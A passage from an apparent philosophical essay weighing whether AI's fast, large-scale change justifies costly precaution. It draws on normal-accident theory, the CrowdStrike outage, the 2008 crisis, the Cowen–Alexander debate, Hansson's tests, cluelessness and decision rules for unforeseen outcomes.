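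In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have accidents like this. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow looked for two properties. The first is a kind of complexity in which parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, which gives operators too little time to work out what is happening before the trouble spreads.

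Perrow thought that extra safety devices often make this worse because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be extremely serious. His conclusion comes close to premise 4, since it would justify giving up a technology without knowing how the accident would happen.

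Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which do dangerous work and seemed to have few accidents. They credited four habits:

- Everyone agrees that safety matters as much as performance.
- Staff share a culture of reliability, which lets leaders leave some decisions to people on the spot.
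- The organisation learns from accidents and near misses.
- It keeps plenty of spare equipment and people.

If these habits are enough, a tightly coupled society might avoid disaster by running its institutions well.

Dulac and colleagues reply that the examples were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. In peacetime an aircraft carrier can delay or divert a landing. The organisations also understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and aircraft carriers had undergone only a few major changes in 75. These organisations' record is therefore poor evidence that good habits would be enough for AI, which changes every few months and which even its developers only partly understand.

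But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. Besides adding spare parts and safety devices, engineers can make a system safer by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or loosening the coupling. People can also prepare for an accident without predicting its cause, as a shipping company does when it provides lifeboats.

This seems right for a ship or a chemical plant, where one organisation controls the design, but it is less clear for a society, where no one has a complete plan of the connections. A bank might not know that its two backup suppliers both rent computers from the same company.

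### How two failures spread, and how long repairs took

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on other organisations' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives a timeline of the outage the company caused. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small update to help detect new methods of attack. A bug in the program that checks updates let a faulty file through. The file made the security software try to read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after sending it.

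By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, including machines at airports, banks and hospitals. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but many that had already crashed could not restart properly. Organisations repaired many of them within hours. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the outage. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines recovered sooner.

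CrowdStrike already loosened the coupling for full versions of its software by releasing them in stages and letting customers stay one or two versions behind. But it sent this type of update to everyone at once to respond quickly to new attacks. After the outage, it promised to stagger these updates too, starting with a small group of computers. Stock exchanges likewise gain time with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall in prices.

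The 2008 financial crisis also spread quickly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* begins with the puzzle of how defaults on risky American mortgages, a small part of the country's credit market and a smaller part of the world's, could ruin banks on two continents. Part of the answer is that banks had bundled the mortgages and sold shares in the bundles around the world. When borrowers stopped paying, lenders couldn't tell which banks had large losses, so they became reluctant to lend to any of them.

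*A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) applies Perrow's theory and treats the unusually high number of defaults as the faulty part that set off a larger failure. Perrow disagreed with this use of the theory. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he accepted that finance was complex and tightly coupled but blamed people at the top for knowingly taking risks for personal gain. He thought complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the damage more widespread.

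This disagreement matters to the argument from scale. If Perrow is right, the best-known modern example of a system failure had a cause that people could have named beforehand, and some did. Preventing it would have required knowing about reckless lending as well as coupling. But even Perrow thought that coupling increased the damage, so looser connections would have helped whatever the cause. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010) recommends that the United States keep a complex and innovative financial system but make it much less tightly coupled.

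Structure didn't decide everything, either. Former staff of the official American inquiry into the crisis, writing in The American Interest (2011), note that JP Morgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and TD Bank survived while other large firms failed, and look for the explanation in how the firms were organised and managed. This gives some support to researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, although the survival of a few banks doesn't show that every bank could have survived at once.

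Recovery from the recession took much longer than the ten days of repairs after the CrowdStrike outage. American unemployment was 5% when the recession began in December 2007, reached 10% in October 2009, and did not return to 5% until the autumn of 2015.

Speed doesn't explain this difference, since CrowdStrike's mistake spread faster. Its engineers knew which file was at fault, and every computer had a recent working state to go back to. Nobody could restore the economy of 2006, because the houses were worth less than people had paid for them, and many families had already lost their homes. Nassim Taleb and co-authors worry about an even worse case, in which connections spread a harm so widely that the whole system can't recover.

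For AI, this means that people need to know how long it would take to recover from a failure, as well as how quickly the failure would happen. A company could replace a faulty model with last month's version in an afternoon. But if a government dismissed half its tax inspectors because it believed AI could do their work, and then found that it couldn't, hiring and training new ones would take years.

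### Whether people could keep up with AI

AI Impacts' argument about loss of control through speed connects these models to AI. To stay in control, people have to notice a problem while it is small, work out what is happening and then change course, and each step takes time.

AI Impacts lists several kinds of speed that could leave too little time to respond, and the evidence for them varies. AI systems could act faster than the people they replace, as software already does. The CrowdStrike outage, which AI did not cause, shows how much can go wrong in 78 minutes. New AI systems could also appear faster than earlier technologies did, or AI could speed up the invention of other things, such as weapons. The 2026 results in mathematics make faster invention more plausible, at least where people can easily check the work. Society itself could also change faster, but the American job market shows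 little sign of this so far.

These kinds of speed need different controls. An operator can put a delay or an automatic cut-off on a trading program without affecting how quickly companies develop new models. Only the other kinds of speed, especially the rate at which new systems appear, are reasons to slow AI development itself.

More fundamentally, AI Impacts also notes that deliberate steering may not play a large role in whether civilisations survive. If most dangers pass because of luck, geography or the habits of millions of people, losing some control would matter less. But this doubt is stronger for the distant past than for the period since 1945. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov talked his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo, and that one person's decision may have mattered a great deal.

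MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same incident in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened within a decade, Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to decide. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and about 30 newly independent countries would have written constitutions within a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations over Cuba and believed that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

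As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the thought experiment taken literally doesn't show that fast change is dangerous, because if everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, people would make the same decisions and only the dates would change. The trouble comes from what they call *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up and people don't. They therefore suggest imagining that technology changes as much as it did in those hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. People would then have far less time to understand each invention before the next one arrived.

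The equation for rate-induced tipping gives the same result. Suppose AI makes outside conditions change faster but also makes the system respond faster. If the system responds twice as fast, its critical rate doubles. Whether the system tips therefore depends on the speed of change divided by the speed of adaptation.

For example, society might now be changing at half its critical rate, the fastest rate it can follow. If AI then made change ten times as fast, society would be changing at five times its critical rate, and a large enough shift would tip it. But society would keep up if AI also made people and institutions adapt at least five times as fast. If society is now changing at only a twentieth of its critical rate, it could absorb the tenfold increase without adapting any faster.

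AI could well speed up some kinds of adaptation. AI Impacts points out that the same systems that bring new risks could also detect them sooner and help people respond. For example, a security team could use AI to find a flaw in its software before an attacker does. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that very capable AI advisers might help significantly, but they doubt that advice would be enough, because people still have to read and understand it, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. A parliament elected every five years will keep that schedule even if its members have better advisers.

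Relying on AI might even slow adaptation. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models how it affects people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In the model, that ability grows more slowly if AI replaces people's own exploration, even though they finish today's tasks faster. It grows faster if AI leads them to explore more. For example, a junior lawyer who lets AI write every contract may learn less about contracts, while one who uses it to test twenty unusual clauses may learn more. The model can't show which kind of use will be more common.

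*The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes further and locates a tipping point. In its simulations, people keep most of their own skills until AI capability reaches about 0.85, on a scale that ends just short of 1, and then their skills collapse. The collapse occurs under every set of assumptions tested, but the threshold varies with the assumptions. The threshold is also a level of capability, so even an exact figure wouldn't show how fast AI could safely reach it.

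Structural accounts therefore show that this type of failure is possible. A large, fast change can push a system out of a state it would have kept under slower change, and tight coupling can spread the damage to people who had nothing to do with the original fault. Investigators could check whether the conditions in these models hold in real systems, for example by measuring how long regulators take to respond to a new product or how many hospitals depend on the same supplier.

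But nobody has estimated the critical rate for a society or knows whether AI will raise or lower it. Someone who shares Erdil's position could accept every equation here and still believe society is far from its limit. To persuade that person to accept a costly slowdown, its defenders would need evidence that institutions are already falling behind and that AI is not helping them catch up.

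## Whether harms nobody has named can count as reasons

Nothing in the models of fast change implies that a system's new state will be worse than its old one. Premise 3 therefore has to add that the unforeseen effects of AI tend to be harmful, or that the harmful ones are harder to undo. This claim is odd because it describes effects that nobody has thought of. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, two well-known bloggers drew opposite conclusions from this kind of ignorance.

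### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for going ahead with AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). When printing began, nobody had a real idea what it would change, and the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks that anyone who could replay history would still choose to have the press. For AI he recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific story about the distant future, including human extinction, as unlikely.

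Cowen's best point is that people who think hard about AI so often grow gloomy because the end of the world is easier to describe than a good future, which requires explaining how everything in it fits together. A nervous flyer can likewise picture a crash more easily than the next ten holidays. If Cowen is right, the existence of many frightening arguments about AI is weak evidence of danger, because people would have produced them even if AI were safe.

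Cowen also expects the long calm that most living Americans have known to end soon, with or without AI. He therefore sees the choice as one between different upheavals, and thinks AI at least offers benefits, including help against other existential risks. He still supports work on AI alignment as a precaution and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Being unable to predict what it would do would not reassure anyone.

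Alexander looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and considers three. One relies on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill humanity, so the next one probably will too. But Alexander can also count about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests that smarter successors nearly always win. (The fossils are less tidy, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have shared East Africa for nearly half a million years.)

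Laplace's rule of succession shows how far apart the estimates from these counts are. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). After a hundred harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is about 1%. After twelve replacements out of twelve, the chance of another is about 93%. The rule can't settle which list AI belongs on, and AI may belong on neither. Derbyshire (2026) discusses the economist G. L. S. Shackle's idea that some decisions are experiments nobody can repeat, because they change what is possible afterwards.

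Another version of Cowen's argument relies on counting scenarios. The aliens might want to study us, convert us or buy uranium, or the ship might be empty. If death were one of a hundred equally likely outcomes, it would have a 1% chance. But the outcomes on a list needn't be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more harmless ones.

In the last version, anything unproven counts as impossible. Alexander's counterexample is the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

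Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and accepts that any such number needs an argument to support it. But he also suggests that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and this rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. Suppose somebody is totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little. At 50% each, the probabilities add up to 150%, although at most one of these outcomes can happen.

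Alexander shows that ignorance alone isn't a reason to relax, but it isn't a reason for alarm either. The starship is frightening because people know that its builders have far better technology than ours and that it is coming here. If astronomers picked up a faint, unexplained hum from deep space, they would be just as ignorant of its cause, but few people would want to evacuate cities.

Cowen isn't a consistent agnostic, since he also predicts that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad. But Alexander never really answers the point that standing still isn't an option, and that point doesn't depend on the fallacy.

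### Two tests for a bare possibility

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, offers a more systematic way to handle such disputes. He was writing about nanotechnology, which some people expected to cure cancer and others expected to replace the human race. Both camps relied on what he calls *mere possibility arguments*, which draw a conclusion from the bare fact that an action could have some effect. For AI, the negative kind runs as follows:

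1. Developing AI could lead to a catastrophe.
2. People should avoid a catastrophe.
3. Therefore people should not develop AI.

The positive kind puts a wonderful result in place of the catastrophe and concludes that people should go ahead.

Some arguments from mere possibility are good. If a visitor to an arms factory points a newly finished pistol at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it could be loaded" is a sufficient reason to stop, even if nothing suggests that it is. But anyone can construct such an argument against almost anything. Nearly any action or failure to act could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, and against picking the ones that suit an opinion one already holds. His two tests require people to look for other possibilities.

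In the *test of alternative effects*, people check an argument from a possible harm by looking for an opposite effect of the same action. The argument fails if that effect is no less plausible than the harm and bringing it about is at least as urgent as preventing the harm. For example, nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but it might also lead to implants that let paralysed people move again. "No less plausible" covers cases in which nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. Someone who argues from a mere possibility therefore can't dismiss a rival possibility as unproven.

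The argument from scale fails this test if it rests only on the possibility of harm. AI could cause a disaster that nobody has described, but it could also bring a benefit that nobody has described, or a familiar one such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A defender could reply that no cure is as urgent as preventing extinction. But AI might also bring a benefit that urgent by preventing extinction itself, perhaps by helping doctors stop an engineered virus.

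Hansson points out in a note that if the two effects are equally urgent, the test only removes the argument against the action. The possible cure and the possible disaster therefore leave open whether people should hurry.

In the *test of alternative causes*, people ask whether a comparable harm is just as plausible without the action. Critics said nanotechnology would widen the gap between those who had it and those who didn't. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do the same, including whatever people funded instead. The objection may be a reason to worry about technology in general, but not to single out nanotechnology.

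A world that held back AI would still face nuclear weapons and pandemics, with less help from AI in dealing with them. The precautions could also have unforeseen effects. An authority strong enough to stop every large AI project in the world would be new. Cowen (2023) objects in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* that worried people are too willing to empower the state against an uncertain danger.

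Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that even safety research makes matters worse under certain assumptions. If AI systems are bound to fail eventually, and safety measures let people build more powerful ones first, the failure will do more damage, much as a climber with good equipment gets higher before falling. Anyone who thinks safety work could prevent the failure altogether will reject the argument, but it does show that we can't assume a precaution is harmless just because it is meant to prevent harm.

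A defender of the argument from scale can answer the test of alternative causes better than the test of alternative effects. According to premise 1, AI will bring an unusually large and fast change, more so than other technologies or slower AI development would. If so, the dangers with and without fast AI are not equal, because people know less about where fast AI would lead. Hansson takes this kind of difference seriously.

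### What makes an unnamed danger serious

The main example in Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005) is a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common one and would eventually replace it. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry about erosion, disease and so on, Hansson thinks it would still be reasonable to refuse the worm because it might have bad effects that nobody has thought of. But it would not be reasonable to oppose a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark because it might, through some bizarre chain of events, lead to a nuclear war, since not building it might also lead to one.

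Hansson gives four features that separate the worm from the bridge. He intends them as an aid to judgement, since he doubts that any exact method could replace judgement.

*Asymmetry of uncertainty* means that one option involves much more uncertainty than the other. For example, people have long experience of soil with ordinary earthworms, but none of soil with the new kind. Hansson considers this feature necessary but not sufficient. Fast AI has it if premise 1 is true. But greater uncertainty doesn't establish premise 3, which concerns whether the unknown effects are bad. The effects of the new worm are also unknown, and they might turn out to benefit farmers.

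Novelty matters because unknown dangers come mainly from things nobody has tried. Physicists once feared that powerful particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. They stopped worrying because particles with at least as much energy constantly hit the Earth from space without destroying it. AI researchers have no such natural experiment for abilities that no system has had before. Companies do release models one after another, so people can watch what each one does, which is a partial substitute. But if new models arrive every few months, people will see only the quickest effects of one before the next appears.

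A danger is also more serious if it has *no limit in space or time*, and AI varies greatly in this respect. A hospital that uses AI to schedule its cleaners can switch it off, and the damage will stay in one building. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. This is a reason to treat publication more cautiously than a trial in one hospital, a distinction we would miss if we worried only about "AI" as a whole.

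The remaining feature is *interference with complex systems in balance*, such as ecosystems or the atmosphere, which people may be unable to restore after a major disturbance. Hansson says the same is arguably true of economies and concludes that reforms should be piecemeal. AI may well interfere with the economy, but the economy hasn't been in balance the way a forest might be. In 1800 most workers in the world farmed, and in rich countries today very few do. The preference for piecemeal reform would also count against an abrupt halt to AI.

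Fast, general-purpose AI therefore resembles the earthworm more than the bridge, most clearly in its novelty and its lack of limits. That is enough reason to investigate its unknown effects, but not to make any particular sacrifice. Hansson gives an example of the harm too much caution can do. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a warning about polywater, a supposed new form of water that might spread and replace all the ordinary water on Earth. If scientists had obeyed it, they would not have repeated the experiments that showed polywater didn't exist. A ban on experiments with capable AI models could similarly prevent researchers from finding out which fears are groundless.

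Nobody has turned these features into a settled method. In *Introduction*, Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) mention several of them as proposals for managing severe uncertainty, but say that much work remains on disruptive innovation.

### Why surprises might lean towards harm

Cowen explains the gloom about AI partly by saying that it is easier to destroy than to create. But if that is true of the world as well as of stories, it is also a reason to expect bad surprises. A child who pokes a screwdriver into a working radio may break it but is very unlikely to improve the sound.

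The biologist Ronald Fisher put this idea into mathematics in 1930, to find out when a random mutation would help an organism. He compared the problem to focusing a microscope. If the picture is already nearly sharp, a tiny random turn of the knobs has almost an even chance of improving it, while a large one will almost certainly blur it. For a system with many features, the chance that a random change is an improvement is roughly

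P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

Here r is the size of the change, n is the number of features, and d is the distance from the best possible arrangement. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 100 features, the formula gives these chances:

| Size of the change | Chance of improvement if the best arrangement is 1 unit away | Chance of improvement if it is 10 units away |
|---|---|---|
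| 0.1 | 31% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 1 | Less than 0.001% | 31% |

Fisher's model seems to provide what the argument from scale needs, because in it the chance of harm rises with the size of the change and nobody has to name the harm. But the tendency toward harm is strong only if the system is already close to its best, and a world in which millions of people die of curable diseases every year surely isn't. More importantly, Fisher's changes are random, whereas people choose which inventions to use and drop many of the ones that disappoint them. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800, during the period of greatest change in history, and random changes to a finely tuned system would not have produced that gain.

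Choosing takes time, however. Oil companies began to add lead to petrol in the 1920s, and most countries took half a century or more to get rid of it. If AI brought a century of inventions in a decade, people would have less time to discard the bad ones before the next lot arrived, and the change would be more like a random one. This is probably the best argument for premise 3. It depends on speed more than size, and it would be weaker if AI also helped people find faults sooner.

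Companies may also produce bad surprises because they look harder for benefits, which they can sell, than for harms to other people. If they have already found most of the benefits when they launch a product, a larger share of the effects they missed will be harmful. Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930 because these gases were neither flammable nor very poisonous. Chemists realised only in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

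The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from such cases in 2001, including the need to respond to ignorance as well as uncertainty. But its cases were known hazards, so they can't show how often surprises are bad. A book about X-rays, penicillin and lasers would contain many pleasant surprises. AI has also attracted an unusual number of people who look for harms before they happen, which should reduce the tendency for its surprises to be bad.

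Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, draws the opposite lesson from history, because people who predicted doom have so often been wrong. Their record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a particular disaster, but it is weaker evidence about harms nobody foresees. In 1930, for example, nobody was predicting a hole in the ozone layer.

#### Losses that last and gains that can wait

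Even if good and bad surprises were equally likely, the bad ones might last longer. The extinction of a species is permanent, while a cure that arrives five years late can still help patients. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, includes threats of severe, irreversible and irreplaceable loss among the conditions that justify extra precaution.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a technology is equally likely to do 100 points of good or 100 points of harm a year, and that nobody can withdraw it once it is adopted. If people adopt it now, their expected gain is zero. Waiting is clearly better, because if they wait five years, learn whether it is good or harmful, and adopt it only if it is good, they can expect to gain 50 points a year from then on.

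Now suppose that people could recognise the bad kind after a year of use and withdraw it. If they adopted the technology now, they could expect 50 points a year from the second year, so by waiting until the sixth they would give up 200 points. The case for delay therefore also requires that the harm be permanent and that people learn something useful while they wait. The second requirement is awkward for the argument from scale, because it is hard to plan research into a danger that nobody has described.

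Many surprises are also less permanent than they look. After governments restricted CFCs, the ozone layer began to recover, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to heal around 2066. Delay can also cause permanent losses. A patient who dies next year gets nothing from a drug that arrives in five years, and a disaster that AI would have prevented is as permanent as one it causes. The asymmetry is strongest for extinction, which would take away everyone's later chances as well. But anyone who relies on that case has to explain why extinction belongs among the likely surprises, which requires at least part of a threat model.

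#### Who writes the history

Cowen's confidence in past technologies rests on the experience of people who lived to benefit from them. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count it, so the hundred inventions that didn't are poor evidence about the risk of extinction. Any historian would find that no past invention had killed everyone, even on a planet where a later one would.

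Survivors can still count disasters that killed many people but not everyone. If inventions often came close to wiping out humanity, many should have killed, say, a tenth of it. Few have, which is some comfort, but the ocean-going ship arguably did. It carried European diseases to the Americas, where perhaps nine in ten people died in little more than a century of epidemics, war and forced labour. Those deaths amounted to roughly a tenth of the world's population.

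Nobody in 1492 could have named the mechanism of the harm that followed, because nobody knew about germs. The harm came from a sudden connection between two populations, the sort of cause the argument from scale relies on. A historian in Seville in 1600 might have called the ship a triumph, though an Aztec historian would not have. One case doesn't show a general tendency towards harm, but it weakens the claim that people have always been glad of their great inventions.

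### Cluelessness

The most serious case for treating unknown effects as balanced comes from moral philosophy. In 2000 James Lenman attacked consequentialism, the view that people should judge actions by their consequences, arguing that nobody knows what most of those consequences will be. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument in steps. Many actions affect which people will be born, and even trivial actions can lead to others that do. If a cyclist holds up a bus for a minute, a passenger may conceive a different child that night, and that child's descendants might include a dictator or the inventor of a vaccine. The effects anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of an action's total effects.

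Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls cases like the bus *simple cluelessness* and replies that they are not much of a problem. The delay might lead to a dictator, but so might the absence of a delay, and we have no reason to think either more likely. We can therefore sensibly treat the unknown effects as equally likely to favour either option, so they cancel out on average, however large they are. If saving a life is worth 1 point and its unknown effects are equally likely to be plus or minus a billion, saving it is still worth 1 point on average. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, likewise argues that invisible high stakes don't change ordinary verdicts about expected value.

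If AI is a simple case, premise 3 fails, because the unnamed effects of developing AI fast and of developing it slowly would cancel out. People would have to decide based on the effects they could name.

But Greaves also describes *complex cluelessness*, in which people have reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. For example, a charity that saves children's lives may affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. AI looks more like the charity than the bus. Rapid progress leaves little time to discard bad inventions, which is a reason to expect harm, but it could also bring earlier cures and better protection against pandemics. Nobody has a common scale for weighing these reasons, so the unknown effects neither cancel out nor clearly favour caution.

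*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, it is as much a problem for Cowen's prediction that the good effects will outweigh the bad as it is for the argument from scale.

Cowen (2006) himself argued, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue despite radical uncertainty about the distant future. He added that having even a slight idea about some major consequences makes the case for cluelessness less plausible. This helps supporters of going ahead with AI, who have more than a slight idea that it could cure diseases. But it also lets their opponents count a slight idea about harm, such as the suspicion that bad uses will spread faster than people can abandon them.

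But a slight reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones supports only slight precaution. Suppose good and bad surprises are equally large and 55% are bad. The average surprise then does a tenth as much net harm as a bad one. If 90% are bad, it does eight tenths as much. Premise 3 is true in both cases, but people would have reason to give up eight times as much to avoid the surprises in the second, and they can't tell from the history of technology which case AI is closer to.

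## Decision rules for outcomes nobody can list

According to premise 4, people should sometimes make large sacrifices even when nobody can state a mechanism or a probability. This is a claim about how to decide, so economists and philosophers can test it on invented cases before applying it to AI. They have proposed several rules that favour caution when something unforeseen might happen. All these rules require some information about the unforeseen outcomes, though some require surprisingly little.

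### What the usual calculation leaves out

People usually compare risky options by their *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A farmer might think that a new crop has a 70% chance of earning $100 an acre more than the old one and a 30% chance of earning $50 less. The expected gain is $70 − $15 = $55 an acre, so the farmer should plant the new crop.

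The calculation is reliable only if the list of outcomes is complete. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, and every outcome needs a value. If the crop might also spread a disease that no botanist has seen, the farmer's list omits it, which in effect gives it a probability of zero.

Professional economists have the same trouble. In 2005 Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent tried to explain why the US Federal Reserve was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s. They modelled the Federal Reserve as weighing three theories of the economy, with starting probabilities for the end of 1959. Two of the theories had not been developed by then, so the real Federal Reserve could not have given them any probability, but Cogley and Sargent gave each of them 1%. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest that these two theories belonged to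 an unlisted remainder.

That remainder is the *catch-all state*, the outcome "none of the above", which people can add to a list to stand for everything unforeseen. Suppose the farmer gives it a probability of 5%. The expected gain becomes

0.95 × 55 + 0.05 × v = 52.25 + 0.05v

where v is the average result if something unforeseen happens. The farmer should still plant the crop unless v is a loss of more than $1,045. This is some progress, because it turns a vague worry into a definite question. But the farmer can't answer the question. A neighbour who fears the crop can put in a loss of $5,000, the company that sells the seed can put in a gain, and the formula works equally well for both.

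### When most surprises are unpleasant

A shopper can't write down the item she has forgotten, but she may know from experience that she usually forgets something. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes how economists came to see the inability to list every outcome as a separate problem from choosing the right probabilities. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, base a rule for caution on knowing from experience that a list of possible outcomes is probably incomplete.

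A decision-maker may have to choose between a well-understood option and one whose consequences depend largely on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only known risks will underestimate the harms of the unfamiliar option, and the precautionary principle corrects for that bias.

Grant and Quiggin illustrate this with a project that may have a hidden hazard. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that officials are considering a chemical plant that would bring benefits of 10. They know of a 10% chance of an accident that would cost 20, so they expect a net gain of 8. They don't know that three plants in ten have a flaw that raises the cost of an accident to 400. A study that costs 1 would reveal the flaw.

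| Policy | Average result, as the officials see it | True average result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −3.4 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless the plant has the flaw | 7 | 4.6 |

The study looks like a waste of money to the officials because they can't think of anything it might find. They will approve the plant and lose 3.4 on average.

Grant and Quiggin offer two rules that would prevent this. The Strong Form excludes every option that is open to unpleasant surprises, as long as a safe option exists. Under this rule, the officials would reject the plant without studying it, because they might pay for a study and still have to reject the plant. Grant and Quiggin find this too conservative, so their Modified Form allows a risky option if it comes with a fallback that limits the damage, such as a study followed by a chance to reject the project.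 They prove that the Modified Form does better than the Strong Form if an unpleasant surprise is less likely than not and the fallback is cheap compared with the project's expected gain.

In the formal result, the Strong Form beats the ordinary calculation only if the ordinary calculation leads to a worse average outcome than the safe option. That depends on the size of the surprises as well as their number, so it isn't enough that "most surprises are unpleasant". If nine surprises in ten bring a loss of 1 and the tenth brings a gain of 100, most are unpleasant, but the average is a gain of 9.1.

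The same reasoning can favour boldness. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2012), Grant and Quiggin apply it to research, where nobody can list the discoveries in advance and surprises are often welcome. A funder who has seen this happen should sometimes choose a research project over a development project that looks better on the foreseeable outcomes, provided that the apparent sacrifice stays within a fixed budget. AI development is both a research project and a possible hazard. Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 3, because neither rule applies until someone shows whether welcome or unwelcome surprises matter more.

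It also depends on premise 5, because Grant and Quiggin's rules need a safe option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, since they all carry some risk. Grant and Quiggin agree that this could happen if no option were safe. Rejecting a chemical plant is fairly safe, because people know what life is like without it. Slowing AI down is less familiar, especially if it requires a new international authority, so the Strong Form might rule out slowing AI down as well as developing it quickly.

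The Modified Form suits AI better. A company could test a model before release and keep the ability to withdraw it, though it loses that ability once people have downloaded copies. The rule could also change who looks for hazards. An owner who keeps a plant's benefits while other people bear the losses from accidents has no reason to commission a study if officials approve plants by default. If officials reject plants by default, the owner will pay 1 for a study that gives a 70% chance of getting 10.

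Grant and Quiggin later gave axioms for their approach in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*. The axioms show that someone could follow the rules consistently, but not that surprises are usually bad.

### A weight for "none of the above"

Dominitz and Manski don't require people to know whether surprises are good or bad on average. They start by giving each possible state of the world a weight μ (mu), between 0 and 1, for how far it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, the weights needn't add up to 1, so somebody can take the catch-all state more seriously without taking any of the foreseen states less seriously.

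Nobody knows how well each option would do in the catch-all state, but people might be willing to set limits on the difference between them. Dominitz and Manski assume only that one option's advantage over the other lies between a lower bound, δ-low, and an upper bound, δ-high. Here the number is caution's advantage over speed, so it is negative if speed turns out better.

Suppose people foresee a single future for AI, with a weight of 1, in which going fast is better than caution by 10. The catch-all state has a weight of 0.2. In that state, caution could be anything from 20 worse to 200 better than going fast, so δ-low is −20 and δ-high is 200.

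One rule, which resembles expected value, is to multiply welfare in each state by the state's weight and add up the results. Caution's weighted advantage in the catch-all state is then between 0.2 × −20 = −4 and 0.2 × 200 = 40. Speed's weighted advantage in the foreseen state is 10, which falls inside that range, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. Caution would be sure to win only if δ-low were at least 50, which means people would have to know that caution would be better by at least 50 in a state nobody had foreseen.

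*Minimax regret* can still give an answer. Under this rule, people choose the option whose worst shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. If they go fast, their worst weighted regret is 0.2 × 200 = 40. If they are cautious, their regret is 10 in the foreseen state and at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the catch-all state. Their worst regret is therefore 10, so under this rule they should be cautious.

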